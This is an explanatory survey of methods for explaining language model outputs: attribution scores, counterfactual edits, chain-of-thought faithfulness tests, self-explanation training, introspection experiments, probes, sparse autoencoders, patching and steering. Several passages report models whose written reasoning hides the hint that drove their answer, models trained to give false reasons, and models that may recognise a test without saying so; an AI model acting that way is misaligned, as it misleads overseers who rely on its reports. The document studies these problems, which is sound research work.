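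Trinh and colleagues describe the shift in rankings after fine-tuning as a failure of faithfulness, which seems too strong for methods that aim to measure causes. A model that has already learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it, so a lower score can be correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend their scores to behave this way. Still, a user who takes a low score to mean that a passage is irrelevant may discard the evidence they need to check the answer.

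MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, adapts LIME and SHAP to long prompts. It scores whole sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME changes only a few parts at a time and ties the number of runs to the number of parts, for example ten runs per part, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of runs. Its version of SHAP considers only combinations of neighbouring parts. MExGen also produces one set of scores for the whole answer. Wei and colleagues note that the SHAP library instead scores every input token separately for each output token, which often cuts words into fragments.

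To test MExGen, the researchers removed up to the top-scoring 20% of tokens and measured how much the answer's score fell. Larger numbers are better. On one summarisation dataset with a small model, MExGen's LIME scored 14.7 and the SHAP library's default method scored 10.7. The gap was much smaller for question answering with Flan-T5-Large, where MExGen's LIME scored 61.2, leave-one-out 59.9 and SHAP's default method 59.4. The largest model in these tests had 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

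Even an accurate attribution score may not help anyone predict a model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. GPT-5-mini saw a smaller model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Naming the sentence that MExGen ranked highest raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the highest-ranked word changed it by −1.1 to +0.6 points. Single words probably carry too little context to be useful, so finer attribution is not always better. The smaller models' own step-by-step reasoning helped more than either, with gains of 18 to 24 points.

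### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual explanation gives the user an altered prompt instead of a list of scores. For the film review, the explanation might be that the model would have answered "positive" if the word "not" had been deleted. Deleting "good" would have raised the probability of "positive" only to 0.4, which is not enough to change the answer.

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, extend this idea from classifiers to written answers. They look for the prompt $x$ that solves

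$$\min_x f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt and $f$ counts the edits. The function $g$ measures whether the answer has changed in the way the user cares about, for example whether the new answer contradicts the old one or is less helpful. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave an evasive reply about the complexity of political trends to a question about right-wing conservatism. When the question mentioned only conservatism, it gave the opposite answer.

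CELL uses only the text output of the model it explains. It masks part of the prompt, has another language model fill the gap, runs the new prompt and scores the answer. The simpler of its two algorithms tries every part, keeps the best edit and repeats with the parts that remain, so a prompt with $n$ parts can take $n(n+1)/2$ runs, or 210 for 20 parts. The other algorithm has a fixed number of runs, which it divides between new edits to the original prompt and further edits to promising ones.

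Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking a language model to write a contrasting prompt, and CELL produced far more contradictions. But the comparison favours CELL, because a language-inference model judged whether the answers contradicted each other, and CELL's search had optimised the same kind of score. CELL's explanations are also incomplete, because the search finds one edit that works, which may not be the smallest, and a different edit might work equally well.

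### Too many subsets, and words that interact

An exact Shapley calculation requires the model's score for every subset of the parts. The number of subsets doubles with each additional part, from four subsets for two parts to about a million for 20. The 98 sentences in the ContextCite example have about $3 \times 10^{29}$ subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore treats exact values as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

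Most ways to reduce the computation sample some subsets or restrict which ones count, as MExGen does. Naudot and colleagues try a sliding window, which computes Shapley values only within short stretches of the prompt. They prove that the resulting scores may not add up to the total change and may differ for equivalent parts. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation by changing the payoff. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point of an answer, and a set of sources receives the highest rating among its members on each point. Exact Shapley values are then quick to calculate, but they divide credit among sources for supporting the answer rather than for causing the model to produce it.

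Leave-one-out has a milder problem, since the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) introduced an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ however long the prompt is. The algorithm requires gradients, so it is an internal method. Its guarantee holds only if the combined effects of several deletions are small enough, an assumption the researchers checked on a model with a billion parameters.

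Single-word scores cannot express interactions, however many subsets an investigator runs. In the film review, "good" alone adds 0.4 and "not" alone subtracts 0.1, which would give a probability of 0.8 if the effects were additive. The actual probability is 0.1, so the interaction contributes −0.7. Shapley values split this equally between the two words, so the scores don't show it as an interaction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods without interactions credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment.

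SPEX writes the model's score as a sum over sets of words:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k)$$

Here $m$ records which words the text keeps, $k$ stands for a set of words, $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the kept words that belong to the set, and $F(k)$ is the set's coefficient. The pair "not good" has a coefficient of −0.175, the same size as the linear model's error. SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero and uses a method from error-correcting codes to choose its altered texts, so it can find the large coefficients without trying every set. It handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, and reproduced models' outputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions.

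SPEX still needs about 38,000 runs for 1,000 inputs, using the settings in its paper and taking the logarithm in its formula to base 2. A successor, ProxySPEX, achieves similar faithfulness with a tenth of the runs, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026). The same paper points out that the human annotations in HotpotQA are flat lists of supporting text, so they can't confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

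### Unnatural prompts and random answers

Deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may then change because the text is odd, not because the missing word mattered. One remedy is to replace words instead of deleting them, as CELL and ReAGent do. ReAGent, which *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses as a baseline, takes its replacements from another language model's predictions. However, natural replacements can put back the information that the investigator meant to remove. If "Houston" replaces "Dallas" in the question about state capitals, the answer is still "Austin", so "Dallas" appears not to matter. Removing whole sentences avoids some of the oddness but gives a less detailed explanation.

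Methods that sample subsets can give different scores on different runs even when the model is deterministic. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, saw SHAP scores vary between runs on a small sentiment classifier, but judged this variation mainly by inspection and did not quantify it.

Chatbots add a second source of randomness because they usually sample their answers. The Shapley formula adds the score for each intermediate subset in some places and subtracts it in others. If the model generates a new answer each time, these terms don't cancel, and the Shapley values no longer sum to the total change. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing one output for each subset and reusing it, but a different set of stored outputs could still give different Shapley values.

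Averaging over many answers reduces the variation slowly. Suppose the film-review model returned only "positive" or "negative", and an investigator estimated each of the four probabilities from 100 answers. The Shapley value for "good" would be 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.04, so 400 runs would not reliably establish even its sign. If the interface gives probabilities, scoring the original answer under each altered prompt avoids this error because the model generates no new answers.

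## The model's own account of its reasoning

An investigator can also ask the model why it gave an answer. This takes one extra question instead of hundreds of altered prompts, and the reply can describe a general rule, which a list of word scores cannot. But the reply may be plausible without describing how the model actually reached its answer, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59.

A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. The model generates an answer $y$ from a prompt $x$, then generates a reason from $x$ and $y$, so the reason cannot have influenced the answer. Claude's account of its sum was post-hoc. With chain of thought, the model first generates reasoning $c$ from $x$, then generates $y$ from $x$ and $c$. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but it may leave out other influences, because the model still has access to the whole prompt when it answers. Reasoning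 models often do both, writing a long chain of thought and then a reply with a shorter justification.

Some post-hoc explanations are easy to check. If a model's explanation is that it would have called a film review positive without the word "not", an investigator can delete the word and ask again in a new conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used consistency checks like this and found that the results depended heavily on the model and dataset. Free-form explanations are harder to check, and the paper found no reason to trust them more.

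### Planting a hint

The most common test of chain of thought starts with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers B. The investigator adds a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and runs the model again. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change. A person or another language model then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The score is

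$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced it, and showed that biased prompts could distort the reasoning without being mentioned in it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers repeated the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write much longer reasoning. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they found that some types of hint were mentioned as little as 25% of the time.

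The measured rate of faithful reasoning depends on how it is judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of reasoning models' responses as faithful, while a pipeline based partly on keyword matching rated 82.6% as faithful. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the test is better for comparing models than for measuring how often any of them is faithful. The study also found that the chain of thought often acknowledged a hint that the final answer omitted. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found almost no cases where the final answer acknowledged a hint that the chain of thought omitted. Users who see only the final answer therefore miss some of the evidence.

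Chance can also look like the effect of a hint. If a model answers C on 40% of runs whether or not the hint is there, a single pair of runs will show a switch to C 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this variation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt while searching for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

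Researchers disagree about what a low score means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might lead the model to arguments for the hinted answer, and the text might describe those arguments accurately. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but an auditor reading it still wouldn't learn that the hint caused the answer. The test also becomes less informative as models improve, because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to score.

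### Altering or cutting the reasoning

Another test, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, is to edit the chain of thought. Suppose the model adds 36 and 59 by writing that 6 plus 9 is 15, so it must carry 1, and that 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. The investigator can cut the text after the first step and ask for the answer immediately, or change "carry 1" to "carry 2" and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written carry, it should answer 105 after the change.

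An answer of 95 is harder to interpret, because the model may have computed the sum without the text, or it may have read the text and silently corrected the error. Other evidence suggests that models can reach answers independently of what they write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work with activation probes in which models settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning. The activity for Texas in the Dallas prompt was also a step the model didn't write down, and Anthropic found similar steps when Claude solved other multi-step problems.

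If editing the chain of thought changes the answer, the model relied on that text, but the text may still be incomplete. A model could depend on every sentence of its argument for answer C and never mention the professor whose opinion led it to that answer, so its chain of thought would pass the editing test but fail the hint test.

### Predicting answers to new questions

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with real records turned into yes-or-no questions, for example whether a patient has heart disease. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the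 possible improvement that the explanation provided:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is one third.

Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 36.5%, across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The result held when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users. This agrees with Hong and Roth's result for the reasoning of smaller models.

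Some explanations were much worse than the average. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG with these replacements was 28% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. They conclude that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. But an explanation from any competent model provides most of the gain. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points might also arise because a model's answers and explanations draw on the same learned associations,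 such as a link between chest pain and heart disease.

Helping someone predict a model's answers is also a weaker standard than accurately describing how the model computes them. Claude's account of carrying the 1 misdescribes how it adds, but would still help someone predict its answers to other sums, because both methods give the correct result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which ran a similar test with people as well as language models, treats prediction as a measure of usefulness.

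### Training for accuracy and training for truth

Developers usually train models on written reasoning to make their answers more accurate. When the reward comes mainly from a check of the final answer, as it did for DeepSeek R1, two chains of thought that reach the same correct answer receive about the same reward, even if one misdescribes how the model got there. Supervised training on explanations written by people can also raise accuracy, but it teaches the model how people explain things. Training a model to give true accounts of itself requires examples that are true of that model, which researchers have to get by experiment.

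Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got them by giving the model preferences they already knew. They invented 100 agents, each of whom chose between two options of one type, such as condos or refrigerators. Five attributes described each option, and random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100 determined how much each attribute counted. The agent chose the option $o$ with the higher total

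$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent, without ever showing them the weights. They estimated the weights each model had actually learned from new choices, then asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. In a second round, they fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half.

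The table gives the correlations between reported and actual weights. The last two rows concern 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New agents, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
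| New agents, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The best comparable correlation for people is about 0.80. However, Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models inspected their own computation. Training the models on the choices may have taught them to describe those choices correctly as a side effect.

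In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of interpretability experiments as training examples. In one task, Qwen3-8B learned to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. In another, it learned to predict the effect of replacing one of its activations with an activation from a different prompt. It got 83.4% of the first predictions and 64.0% of the second exactly right, compared with 8.9% and 5.0% before training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, got 58.1% and 54.1%.

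The researchers take this difference as evidence of privileged access. They found a similar pattern when models described which texts activate a given direction in their activations. In that test, however, Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's directions just as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so having similar activations may be enough to describe them.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found that each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement with the other results. A model can predict what it would answer without a hint by working out the answer to the question, and another model will often work out a different one. That shortcut is less useful for predicting whether an edit will change some feature of a long response.

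Training creates a further problem, since it may change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e\mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x))\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the correct explanation $e$ in answer to a question $q$ about its behaviour. The second penalises ordinary answers that differ from those of the original model, $p_0$. Training still changed some of these answers. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals, although every training example described the old behaviour.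 Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better. In the hint task, changes to activations that shifted the model's answers also shifted its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The explanations and answers therefore seem to share some computation.

### Asking about an inserted concept

Introspection experiments test whether a model can report on its activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's activations as it was asked to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

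A response counted as a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept. If the concept came first, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, as in a response that mentioned amphitheatres and then remarked that this was odd. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that a change in the activations can cause a correct report.

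Other experiments suggest that the reports convey little about what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested injections of 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The injections also led it to agree with false claims. At one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, which was less often than it reported injections.

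Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. The models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

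The three researchers also re-examined the experiment in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, where models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words' embeddings predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better, so the models did not need access to their later activations.

How often a model reports an injection also depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, so a denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported injections about as often when there was none as when there was one. In the chat version, removing a direction associated with refusals raised correct detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek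 and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

### Trust outside the test setting

A correct report shows that some process in the model can produce that kind of report under those conditions, but a different question may engage a different process. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms. Success at one is therefore little reason to trust the other. Lindsey similarly notes that when Claude correctly names an injected concept and adds that it feels "overly intense", the experiment confirms only the name.

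Gains from training can also be narrow. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models to write reasoning that another model could use to predict their answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Their own training transferred better. Models that had practised yes-or-no predictions about ordinary conversations improved on planted hints and on transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool, where they did about as well as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text. Researchers also dispute whether rewarding the reasoning text is safe.

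Open-ended explanations, which could reveal a cause nobody had thought to ask about, transferred less well. After training on them, Qwen3.5-397B correctly attributed its answers to hints 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On new conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

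Incentives may also matter. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study had no clear reason to misreport their criteria, yet the average NSG ranged from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6% on moral dilemmas. Models can also learn to give false reasons, as some in the Pando benchmark did. Anyone who can run a model can check its claim that deleting a sentence would change its answer. It is harder to check whether the model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it, and a reliable self-report would be most valuable in such a case.

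## Reading and changing the model's internal states

Investigators with access to a model's activations do not have to rely on what the model writes about itself. For example, they can look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, even if its answer never mentions this. However, activations can contain information that has no effect on the output.

A small invented model shows the problem. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, $h = (1, 2)$, and its output score is three times the first number:

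$$s = 3h_1$$

A probe can read the second number perfectly, but deleting that number doesn't change the score. Setting the first number to zero lowers the score from 3 to 0. The probe shows that the information is present, but it takes a deletion to find out whether the model uses it.

Surveys do not always distinguish these two findings. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides internal methods into those that locate the components responsible for a behaviour and those that change them. It puts both probes and methods that measure causal effects in the first group.

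### Attention maps and the logit lens

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel with separate matrices. An attention map shows one head's weights, which are how much each position draws on itself and on each earlier position. Some heads have recognisable patterns. For example, an induction head copies from earlier text, so if a document has already mentioned "Dallas, Texas", the head can help predict "Texas" after the next "Dallas".

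An attention map shows where a head attends but not what it passes on, which depends on the value and output matrices. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. If A would raise the score for "Austin" by 0.1 at full weight and B would raise it by 5, then A contributes 0.09 and B contributes 0.5, although A looks far more important on the map. In later layers, each position also holds information from other tokens, so attention to "containing" may bring in information about "Dallas".

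Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention weights could often give a text classifier the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights constructed to preserve one prediction are not necessarily weights that a trained model would produce. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't establish that attention weights are evidence of what caused a model's output.

The logit lens applies the model's last step to an unfinished computation. It takes the running sum after layer $\ell$ and converts it to probabilities as if no more layers followed:

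$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

For the Dallas prompt, this would show the layer at which "Austin" becomes the leading candidate. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. It needs no training, but its results are only candidates for the next token, and they can be misleading for early layers if those layers represent information differently from the last one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes the problem with early layers less serious than many researchers had assumed, at least for what neurons contribute.

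### Probes

A probe looks for a property that the investigator has chosen in advance. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

To train a probe for text about cats, a researcher records activations from texts about cats and from other texts, then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the first group and low for the second. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler version, which averages the activations from the texts about cats and uses the direction of that average. Both versions assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

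Real models contain unused information, like the second number in the invented model. In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, using data in which a property such as tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the models' activations.

A probe can also learn the answer from its own training instead of finding it in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by giving each word an arbitrary label and training probes to predict the labels. A flexible probe could learn many of them. Comparing a probe's accuracy on the real property with its accuracy on arbitrary labels gives a better idea of how much the activations contributed.

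Neither objection rules out using a probe as a detector. A company that wants to flag harmful requests needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses it. But if the model doesn't use the signal, changing it won't change the model's behaviour, and the behaviour may later change while the signal stays the same.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to find other concepts, and partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps only partly with the others.

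Two numbers can represent three concepts in this way, with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Each direction represents one concept, but the first number has no single meaning because it changes when any of the three concepts is present. The arrangement works best when concepts rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, and activating "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple".

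A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It computes a long list of feature activations $a$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from them:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

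$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many features at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations. The language model's weights stay fixed. Afterwards, people or another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

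The penalty causes some of the method's problems. Suppose the activations contain one concept at a strength of exactly 1, and a feature has the right direction. The loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder gives 0.9, even though 1 would produce no reconstruction error. Real autoencoders lose much more. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder in 2024, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

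Features can also split. Suppose a text about dogs activates two perpendicular directions, "animal" and "dog", each at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations at a strength of about 1.41, so it adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "animal" feature may not activate on texts about dogs, so an auditor who relied on it would miss them. Larger dictionaries have room for more such splits, so the number of features is a poor measure of how many concepts the model has.

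Other features have less precise meanings. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the label, and that different teams got different features from the same model. A list of separate features also leaves out how concepts relate to one another. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* gives the example of networks that arrange the days of the week in a plane, where a rotation turns each day into the next, a structure that seven separate features would not show.

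The labels may score well even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings. A control that gave the same token a different random embedding each time it appeared scored near chance.

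One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that structure. A network can have a feature that activates only on the word "serendipitous", which is easy to label, without having learned anything. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random models did not. The result therefore casts more doubt on the score than on the features. The gap in scores was also larger for the smallest models.

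### Translating activations into words

Labelling features one at a time is slow, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. They take an activation from the model under study, put it into a second model's input in place of a token's embedding, and ask the second model what the activation represents. They train the second model on activations whose content they already know. Li and colleagues trained models on a version of this task, in which the models described the texts that activate a given direction.

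A second model that describes activations in words can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe, but its mistakes are hard to spot because they are fluent sentences. Suppose it receives an activation from the word "Dallas" and answers "Texas". The model under study may have computed the state, or the second model may have inferred it from "Dallas". If the second model does equally well when given the prompt as ordinary text, its description adds little evidence about the activations. A stronger test is to replace the Texas activity with California activity and check whether the description changes to match.

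### Gradients, ablation and patching

Causal methods test or estimate what happens when an activation changes. Gradient attribution estimates the effect without making the change. For a change $\delta$ to the hidden state,

$$s(h+\delta) \approx s(h) + \delta^\top \nabla s(h)$$

where $\nabla s(h)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. In the invented model the gradient is $(3, 0)$. The estimate for deleting the first number is −3 and the estimate for deleting the second is 0, and both are exact because the model is linear. One backward calculation gives estimates for every activation in a model, while testing each one separately could take millions of runs.

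In real models, slopes change as the activations do. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small project on one base model, found that these scores were good for selecting candidates but overestimated the effects of larger changes. The scores can also underestimate effects. Suppose part of a model computes $\min(h_1, 1)$ and $h_1$ is 2. The slope there is zero, so the gradient method gives $h_1$ a score of zero, although setting $h_1$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

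Relevance patching addresses this by replacing the slope with a rule that divides each step's output among its inputs. A simple rule uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.5 here. Multiplying that by the change of −2 gives −1, the correct effect. The rule is still an approximation. If $h_1$ went from 2 to 1.5, the rule would predict a fall of 0.25, but the output would stay at 1. Researchers therefore usually confirm the most important results by changing the activations and running the model.

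Ablation is the simplest such test. The investigator sets an activation to zero or to its average over many texts, or removes one direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - (h^\top v)\,v$$

A large effect can be misleading. If an activation normally lies between 10 and 12, setting it to zero creates a state the later layers have never processed, and that alone may change the output. Replacing the activation with its average value is usually safer. A component can also seem useless when it isn't, because another component may supply the same information. Removing either one may then have no effect, just as removing one of two documents that state the same fact from a prompt may not change the model's answer.

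Activation patching avoids some of the unnatural states by taking the replacement from another run of the model. Lindsey and colleagues' exchange of Texas activity for California activity, which turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", followed this approach with features in place of raw activations. Researchers often express the effect as a share of the difference between the two runs:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{original}}}$$

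Suppose another prompt gives the invented model the state $(4, 7)$ and so a score of 12. Copying the first number of that state into the original run raises the score from 3 to 12, so $R = 1$. Copying the second number leaves the score at 3, so $R = 0$.

The choice of the other prompt determines what exchanging activations can reveal. The Dallas and Oakland prompts both ask for a capital, so exchanging their activations reveals how the model represents the state but not how it represents the request for a capital. Studying the request would require prompts that ask for different things, perhaps one for the capital and one for the governor.

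### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. In the invented model, steering along $(1, 0)$ with $\alpha = 2$ raises the score from 3 to 9, and steering along $(0, 1)$ leaves the score unchanged. Researchers can get $v$ by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another, as Lindsey did for his injected concepts. They can also use the direction of an autoencoder feature.

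A well-known case is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic let the public try for a day in 2024. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, explains that Anthropic added a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the model's representation of every word. The model then brought up the bridge whatever it was asked. This is good evidence, beyond the texts that activated the feature, that the feature was connected to the concept in the model's outputs.

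Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, which is weaker than showing that it did so in an ordinary run. Suppose the invented model had an extra term that was zero in normal use:

$$s = 3h_1 + 10\max(0,\, h_2 - 5)$$

With $h = (1, 2)$, deleting the second number still changes nothing, but steering along $(0, 1)$ with $\alpha = 6$ raises it to 8 and adds 30 to the score. A researcher who tried only strong steering would wrongly conclude that the second number had been affecting the output. Smaller values of $\alpha$, within the range that occurs in ordinary text, give more relevant evidence.

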